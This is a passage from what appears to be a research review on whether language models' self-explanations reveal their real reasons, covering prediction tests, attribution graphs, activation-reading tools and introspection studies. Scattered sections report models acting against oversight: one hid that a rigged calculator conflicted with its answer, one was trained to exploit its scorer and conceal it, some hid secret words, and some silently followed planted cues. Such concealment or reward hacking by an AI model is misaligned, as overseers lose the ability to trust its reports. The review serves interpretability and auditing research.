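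The researchers then trained both models on reports from CHIVE's investigations, which list the causes of a behaviour and the edits that support them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. Strong predictors could already judge the effects of many edits from the conversation alone, and the explanations misled them with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

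In tests that planted cues in multiple-choice questions, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the cue in 59 percent of the cases where the cue had changed the answer and in 58 percent of those where it had not. Training had taught it to cite cues whether or not they had affected the answer. The larger model did better, citing the cue in 70 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second.

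### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalized gain of 29 percent in Mayne and colleagues' test. Karvonen and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode, but most of the Gemma 3 models, which have no such mode, also scored well in Mayne and colleagues' test.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the tasks did. A patient's record has a limited number of features, so an explanation can cover most of those that matter, and the second record differs from the first in only one or two. A conversation can be long and messy, and the edit may change a detail that the explanation doesn't cover.

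The choice of cases probably matters too. CHIVE keeps unexpected behaviours, so the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. Its ineffective edits are hard to dismiss at a glance because the investigating model had selected them as worth testing. Ordinary predictions about heart disease are more likely to follow criteria that anyone would guess, as the judgments of intelligence did in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment.

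A gain of zero does not prove that an explanation is false. Karvonen and colleagues note that weak predictors may fail to use a good explanation, and strong ones may already have most of the information it contains. Still, the result means that someone trying to find out why a model made a strange mistake should expect little help from the model's own explanation.

### Human readers

The predictors in both studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, if at all. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce with 700 predictions in each condition.

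Hong and Roth also describe participants who changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

Language models appeared to benefit much more from explanations, which raised accuracy by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 points for a weaker one. But on the questions that people also answered, the judge and the people made the same prediction only about 60 percent of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person as much.

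The results also varied with the follow-up questions. People gained 6 points when the researchers added relevant facts to the question, and lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it.

### Self-explanations compared with measured influences

*Feature attributions* are measurements of the influence of each part of the input, such as those that SHAP produces, and they do not rely on the model's own account. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, turned such measurements into plain sentences, which stated, for example, which sentence of a passage the model had mainly relied on. They compared these with self-explanations. Three small models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The gains in exactly correct predictions were as follows:

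| Explanation | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Measured influences reworded by a language model | About 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

The measured influences were more useful than explanations written after the answer, provided they were presented as whole sentences. Rewording them to read more fluently removed most of the benefit.

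Chains of thought scored high largely because they contained information that was useful for predicting any model. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points for predictions about Llama 3 and by 18 points for predictions about the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama 3. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This was mainly information about the passage, but it helped GPT-5 mini predict that the model would find no answer to a question about the eastern office.

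This may also explain why chains of thought had no advantage in Chen and colleagues' study or in Hong and Roth's earlier one. The follow-up questions in those studies did not reuse a passage already analysed in the chain of thought.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor can also answer the question itself and assume that the model will give the same answer. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this in a related test, where language models predicted the decisions of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. In most versions of the test, the language models first saw examples of the classifier's decisions, with or without explanations.

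The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would match it only 50 percent of the time. Predictors that knew only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. Even if they matched all of its correct answers, they must also have matched at least 40 percent of its wrong ones to reach 70 percent overall. They had seen none of its decisions, so they probably solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap in errors between language models.

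Adding explanations changed few predictions, even when the explanations were very different. One method linked the class "dentist" to words about teeth and dentistry. Another gave only words about professors and scholarship, which counted against that class. The average score on the same group of biographies was 71 percent with either method.

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but creates another. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the predictor has to work out what Class 0 means. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only links Class 0 to the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with, although it contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

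This second problem matters less for Mayne and colleagues' test, because their predictors are given the original answer and have to predict a different one. The first problem still applies. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations corrects for what a predictor can work out alone, but a predictor may still give the answer it would have given alone, even when a good explanation points to another. Poché and colleagues tested only non-reasoning predictors with up to 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

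### Baselines for a fair test

Taken together, these studies suggest several comparisons:

| What the predictor sees | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Only the new question | How well the predictor does by answering the question itself |
| The new question, the original question and the model's answer | What the explanation adds to the answer |
| An explanation that only names the answer | Whether the score rewards leakage |
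| Another model's explanation of the same answer | How much of the gain is general information about the task |
| A justification of an answer the model did not choose | Whether the test can detect a bad explanation |

The choice of baseline can reverse how models rank. Qwen 3 0.6B gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer. Compared with seeing only the new question, also seeing the model's answer to another question and its explanation improved predictions more for this model than for any other in the Qwen 3 family. But adding the explanation to the answer improved predictions less for this model than for any of the others.

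Poché and colleagues also recommend including many cases that the model gets wrong, because a predictor cannot match the model's wrong answers just by answering correctly. They advise researchers to choose tasks that predictors cannot easily solve from prior knowledge, to use several predictors and to report each one's results separately. Researchers should also repeat the test often enough to get stable estimates, and report both the size of the gain and whether it is statistically significant.

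### What an average gain leaves out

Suppose explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 80 to 86 out of 100. They may have corrected six mistakes and caused none, or corrected 16 and caused 10. The normalized gain is 30 percent either way, but in the second case 10 of the predictions would have been right without the explanation. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by counting corrected and newly wrong predictions separately, as Hong and Roth did in their comparison with feature attributions.

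An average also hides rare failures. If a bank's model gives misleading explanations only in the 2 percent of test cases where an applicant's neighbourhood decides the outcome, the predictors' accuracy can fall by at most 2 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure may not provide enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations would remain as informative if a model had an incentive to hide its reasons.

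A model's stated confidence gives some indication of how informative its explanation is. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 points at medium confidence and 3 at low. But across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct no more often than the others, so a doctor should not take high confidence as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

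## Checking the explanation against the model's internals

Tests of inputs, outputs and written reasoning cannot resolve some questions, such as whether a model wrote its reasoning after settling on an answer or solved the question twice. Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside it for the steps that produced an answer. They find an internal state that seems to matter, work out what it represents, change it, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. Finding and interpreting the state suggests what to test, but only changing it and observing the result tests the explanation.

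### Finding a step and changing it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

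Single neurons don't help much with such a question, because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute model that imitates the original using 30 million *features*. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, which the researchers identified by reading the texts that activated it. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how the substitute's features contributed to one another and to the answer. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model seemed to use a shortcut alongside these two steps.

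The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested its account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

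This is strong evidence for the intermediate step. If the Texas features had only accompanied a memorised answer, replacing them would not have produced the capital of California. The researchers also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In another case, Lindsey and colleagues compared their trace of a model's calculation with the model's own account of it. They asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

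The graph showed a different method. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ended in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the graph showed a rough estimate instead of the carrying that the explanation described.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also appeared in unexpected places, such as a list of academic references, where it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature's label therefore seems accurate.

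Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its calculation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted its weights. Checking the argument would not have exposed the mismatch, because carrying is a valid method and gives the right answer. But one example cannot show how often such mismatches occur.

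### What the substitute model leaves out

The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, so the researchers fill the gaps with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token, but they do not explain them. If a step works by changing these patterns, the graph does not show it. This happened when they traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

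Šekrst and Geld add that a substitute can match the original's outputs even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. Interventions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The Texas and California features belong to the substitute, but the original model produced "Sacramento". If the account of the original were wrong, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear.

Suppose a bank traces a loan refusal and finds that features for the applicant's neighbourhood contributed to it. It can suppress those features and run the application again. If the graph contains no such features, the neighbourhood may still have influenced the refusal through the attention patterns or the error nodes.

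### Turning activations into sentences

Graphs take a lot of human work for each prompt. A natural language autoencoder does the reading automatically. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such systems for three Claude models. The copy of the model that describes activations, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h in place of a word. The copy that rebuilds them, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two, E‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

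FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The three systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for moving away from the style of those summaries. This is partly why its descriptions sound like reports of thoughts.

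The tool can still produce useful leads. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to use a calculator on a problem whose answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem.

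The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The descriptions were right more often about broad themes than about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read for themes, treat the descriptions as hypotheses, and confirm them by other methods. The tool also needs about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

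### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the question comes after a row of placeholder tokens, and software adds one activation v to the oracle's own internal state h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a suitable strength. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The questions covered the instructions a model had received, whether a text was positive or true, and which tokens came just before or after the activation.

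The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had been separately trained to hide something. Twenty models played a word game in which they gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading internals. When given the difference between a model's activations before and after training, an oracle could also identify the training content as risky financial advice.

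*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults: oracles invent details, give answers too vague to test, and sometimes reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that. The last fault, "text inversion", is a serious problem for checking self-explanations, because the oracle is then guessing from the prompt, as any outside reader could, and provides no evidence about the model's processing.

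A new training recipe reduced the first two faults, though the oracles still invent details frequently. Asking repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree, a method called self-consistency, also helps. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues collected ten answers per case and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases still had an answer. They could measure this improvement only because they knew the secret words.

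### Identifying a state and saying what it does

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about it, so Šekrst and Geld separate the parts of a description that identify a state from the parts that describe what it does. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Researchers could distinguish the two claims by changing the state and observing the model's behaviour.

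Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some evidence that a claim's truth affects how well the reconstructor works. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close the topic is. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

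Experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence. In one, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of an activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit did not name a number, so it probably did more than promote a particular word.

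Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice. They object to calling that state the model's belief about the reward, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs could respond in the same way. The result is also fragile, since the setup did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld propose conditions that a description must meet before it counts as evidence about what a state does. *Independence* requires a check that could refute the description and that the verbalizer could not have adapted to in training. *Reference* requires the description to be about the state as well as caused by it. The activation helps to cause the text, but so do the fixed prompt, the summaries from Claude and the penalty on changes of style. They therefore want tools to display the two parts of a description separately, and to mark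 the characterising part as a hypothesis until it has passed a test by intervention. They also want a stricter standard where a mistake would be more serious.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend something close to this, but Šekrst and Geld doubt whether corroboration is available where people most want the tool. One important use is to detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, which nobody can observe directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that their measure was higher on test transcripts than on ordinary ones, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. But the results would look the same if the measure were detecting a response to artificial-sounding prompts rather than a suspicion of being tested.

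*How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids the word "false" even for a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. Such a description is unlikely to be true of the underlying computation, but nobody can rule it out. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, is less careful, with a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say".

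### Three tools tested on ordinary behaviour

CHIVE, the collection of surprising behaviours and tested edits, can be used to score such tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor a transcript and a claim that a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor could query a tool up to five times before estimating the probability that the claim was true. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of labelled features.

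The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each number is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
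| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with Qwen3-8B either. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The predictors did use the tools' output, but it misled them about as often as it helped. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user had not named a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. It had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

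The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, a judge found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's descriptions for only three (0.6 percent). Without such statements, the predictor tended to predict that the edit would do nothing. With the autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

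The same kinds of tools had helped in audits of specially trained models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it did so. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues think such models are easier to audit because their training leaves them with active concepts that don't fit the prompt. In the word game, the secret word is active inside the model but absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is already in the prompt. When a model misreads a function because its parameters are called max and min, the auditor learns nothing new by finding "max" in the activations.

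Another possible reason is that activations don't contain the link between cause and behaviour, in which case a tool would need the weights or the connections between steps. Or the link may be there, but current tools or predictors fail to reveal it. The experiment doesn't show which reason is right. It also excluded tools that change the model's internal state, because using one would come close to running the edit itself. Its result is therefore not evidence against interventions such as the Texas swap.

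Karvonen and colleagues also question how much these tools help generate hypotheses. They described four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the rigged calculator, it was always the first guess. An auditor who wants to explain one odd answer may therefore do as well without these tools, by asking a model for likely causes and testing each one by editing the prompt.

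### Does the explanation draw on the cause?

An explanation can omit a cause even when the computation that produced it used that cause. Eftekharizadeh looked inside models that had followed the "domain expert" cue to test whether this happens. Over 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of choosing the endorsed wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

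Mentions are rare even when counted carefully. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a keyword search had flagged and screened the rest for mentions the search had missed. Among 8,464 explanations from four models, it had missed only eight, seven of them because the 48-token limit had cut the sentence short.

For the internal tests, Eftekharizadeh set the model's answer to option X, which the expert had endorsed, and had the model continue from "Why did you choose (X)? Because". In a second version of each prompt, the expert endorsed a different wrong option. If the computation behind the explanation uses the cue, the model's internal states should encode which option the expert endorsed, and that information should affect the explanation.

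Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for this. Eftekharizadeh paired each kind with a control that repeats the procedure but leaves out which option the expert named.

| Evidence | What looked promising | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry the cue's effect | They had 2.4 times the effect of random parts on one set of questions | Random parts of the same type and layer, with a minimum signal strength | On another set the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the signal was too weak |
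| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | The next-word probabilities moved by 0.194 | Activations copied from a run with the other cue | They moved by 0.189 |
| The activations reveal which option the expert named | A fitted model accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation | The same fit with scrambled labels | In the strongest case, it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect |

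Copying activations across therefore changed the explanation, but it hardly mattered which cue they came from. Almost any activation copied from elsewhere would have disturbed the computation.

### The scrambled-label control

Recovering the cue from the activations was easy, so the harder question was whether the explanation depended on what Eftekharizadeh had recovered. The fit gives a direction v in the space of activations that separates one endorsed option from another. Eftekharizadeh erased that direction from the state h at the point where the model gives its answer:

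h ← h − ⟨h, v⟩ v

The product ⟨h, v⟩ is how much of h lies along v, so subtracting this part leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the explanation depends on the information, its next-word probabilities should move towards what they would be with the other cue.

In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, the only clear effect came from replacing the part along v instead of erasing it, and it was about 0.01 percent as large as the effect of changing the cue. Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest result, at 0.28 percent, and erasing the cue direction had more effect than erasing a random direction with similar statistics in all three repetitions. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that the explanation used the cue.

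Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which options the expert had named and fitted a direction by the same method. This direction should contain no information about the cue's identity, yet erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. That result failed a rule fixed in advance, which required the share to be below 50 percent even at the upper end of its uncertainty range. The two edits were about equally large, so a difference in size does not explain the failure.

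The control is imperfect because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the fit compared. But the original effect was so small that, even if it had passed the control, it would have been evidence of only a very small influence through this route.

### One qualified pass

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the rule. When Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of its state along the cue direction with its value under the other cue, the probabilities moved by 0.047 percent of the natural effect, more than with either control in all three repetitions.

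However, the cue edit was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and about twelve times as large as the random one, and a larger edit may have a larger effect whatever information it carries. Besides naming different options, the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain in one prompt and disagrees with it in the other, so the model may have responded to the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass under the rule but does not conclude that the explanation used the cue's identity.

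### Why a failed control means "not established"

A failed control shows that a result was poor evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true. Eftekharizadeh's edits changed one direction at one position in one layer, and the information could have reached the explanation in another form or through other parts of the network. The cue's words also remained in the prompt, so the model could still use them when generating the explanation.

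The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, to avoid being accused of searching for a layer that gave the desired effect. In two of the models this was layer 2 or 3, close to the input, where the network has barely processed the words. A later layer might matter more to the explanation even if the cue is harder to recover there. The study therefore leaves open whether the explanations drew on the cue.

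The same caution applies to a bank that erases a "neighbourhood" direction from its model and sees no change in a loan decision, because it has tested only one place where the information might have been. If the bank instead changes the neighbourhood in the application and runs the model again, it tests every way that entry could affect the decision, without needing to know where in the model this happens.

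## Whether models know things about themselves that outsiders cannot see

A bank that doubts its model's explanation can edit the application and run it again, or look inside the network, but asking the model is much easier. There is a serious argument for treating its answer as some evidence. The same weights produce the decision and the explanation, so the model already contains the process that an outsider must infer from examples. People seem to have a similar advantage, since Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices better than observers who had seen every choice. *Privileged access* is information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs cannot. If models have it, the bank could learn things from their explanations that no record of past decisions contains.

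### The standard test

As with Nisbett and Wilson's participants, an accurate self-report proves little if an outsider would have said the same. The standard test therefore uses two models, M1 and M2. Both learn from the same examples of M1's behaviour, and both then predict what M1 will do in new cases:

self-advantage = (accuracy of M1 about M1) − (accuracy of M2 about M1)

M1 could also win because it is better at prediction in general, so researchers repeat the test with the roles reversed.

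Later studies take this design from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models about hypothetical answers, such as whether the model would continue "1, 4, 6" with an even or an odd number, or what the second letter of its next word would be. The models had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 such questions, with answers taken from M1's real behaviour, and then tested it on six sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

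Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly rose after the first 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

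In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This extra training included no questions asking the model about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. The model was therefore not just repeating facts it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

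Before training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even trained models failed when the answer was long. They could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models rely on "self-simulation", in which the network would compute its answer and then work out the requested property, all before writing a word. This is feasible when the answer is a single number, but a film review is too long to compute this way.

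Self-simulation would tell a model what it would answer, but not why. In the experiment that came closest to testing knowledge of causes, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues as having found no privileged access in tests with hints. That describes this experiment fairly, but a reader could easily miss that *Looking Inward* mainly found the opposite.

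### Models trained to describe their own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used established methods to measure what happens inside a model, then trained models to describe the results in words. In one task, the model had to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if the researchers removed a line such as "Hint: A", and what the new answer would be. Qwen3-8B predicted both correctly for itself in 83.4 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted both correctly for Qwen in 58.1 percent. Without training, Qwen scored 8.9 percent and predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases, although its answer changed in about half.

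In another task, the researchers took an activation from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and inserted it while the model processed "Paris is the capital of". The trained model had to predict the effect. Qwen was right about itself 64.0 percent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 54.1 percent of the time. But Qwen still scored 59.9 percent when it learned the task without seeing the activation, so much of its lead did not come from reading that internal state. It may have come from working out its own likely answers, as in self-simulation.

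The third task was to describe which texts activate a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results for several explainers, all trained on the same descriptions. The first score, out of 100, measures how closely an explainer's descriptions agree with existing descriptions of features. The second measures how well its descriptions predict when whole activations respond to a text. The training did not include whole activations as inputs.

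| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | Identical before training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar known feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |

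Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned versions of a model explain it better than other models do, but their table supports the slightly different conclusion that similar activations help, along with some skill at following instructions. Close relatives of the target did about as well as the target itself, and a much larger relative with different activations did worse. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself only 43.5. An auditor could therefore get the same benefit from a close relative of the model under investigation. Even when a model explains itself in these experiments, the explainer is a modified copy, because training changes it while the target stays fixed.

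Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a related objection to the standard test. Differences in training data may make each of two models better at predicting itself, even if neither introspects. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has nearly the same knowledge as the target. They found no sign of introspection in models' judgments about language.

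### Planted internal states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the prompt named the concept, so an outsider who read the conversation could not have known which concept he had added.

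With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In the capitals example, it mentioned loudness or shouting before the pattern had visibly influenced its text, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own earlier words. This is some of the most direct evidence for privileged access, but Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

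Several later papers, listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), examine what such a report contains. The title of Lederman and Mahowald's paper, *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, implies that a model can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Fornasiere and colleagues report that models recognise random noise in their activations, which has no meaning to identify. Detection alone would not help the doctor, who needs to know whether the deciding factor was age or smoking. Even if a model named every planted concept, that would not show that it could identify which of its ordinary internal states had led to a diagnosis.

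### Whose explanation predicts the model best?

Mayne and colleagues tested actual explanations of answers. To find out whether the gains in their main study depended on which model wrote the explanation, they replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. They also left out predictors related to either model.

Self-written explanations had a higher normalized gain than the others in all five model families. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemma 3, 2.3 for Claude 4.5, 2.7 for Gemini 3, 3.0 for Qwen 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the gain was 35.9 percent with self-written explanations and 31.7 percent with the others.

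One case shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a mixture of low pay, junior position, age and education. The second record described someone with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different predictions for it. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer after reading that model's own explanation, and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

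Some models reason before they answer, and their explanations might draw on reasoning text that the other explainers did not have. That cannot be the whole cause of the advantage, because Gemma 3 models produce no such text. GPT-5.2 also kept an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off, although the uncertainty range was wide (4.5 to 13.2).

Mayne and colleagues go too far when they conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. The other explainers in their study saw only one question and one answer, and had not been trained on thousands of the target's other answers, as M2 had in Binder and colleagues' test. Mayne and colleagues' study shows that a model explains its own answer better than an observer that has seen only that answer, but an observer that had seen many more might have done equally well.

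This advantage could also arise in a simpler way. Suppose GPT-5.2 consistently tends to treat a short stay as a sign that someone will leave. That tendency could shape both its prediction and the reasons it writes when asked. The explanation would then be useful even if the model had no access to how it made this particular prediction.

### An outsider that did equally well

CHIVE makes the missing comparison with an informed outsider. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model once on 23,944 claims about itself and once on the same number about the other. Both predictors of a given model were trained on the same data about it. They then tested the predictors on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

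Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, at least for these behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation and was not trained on either target, did about as well as all four trained predictors or slightly better.

### What could reconcile the findings

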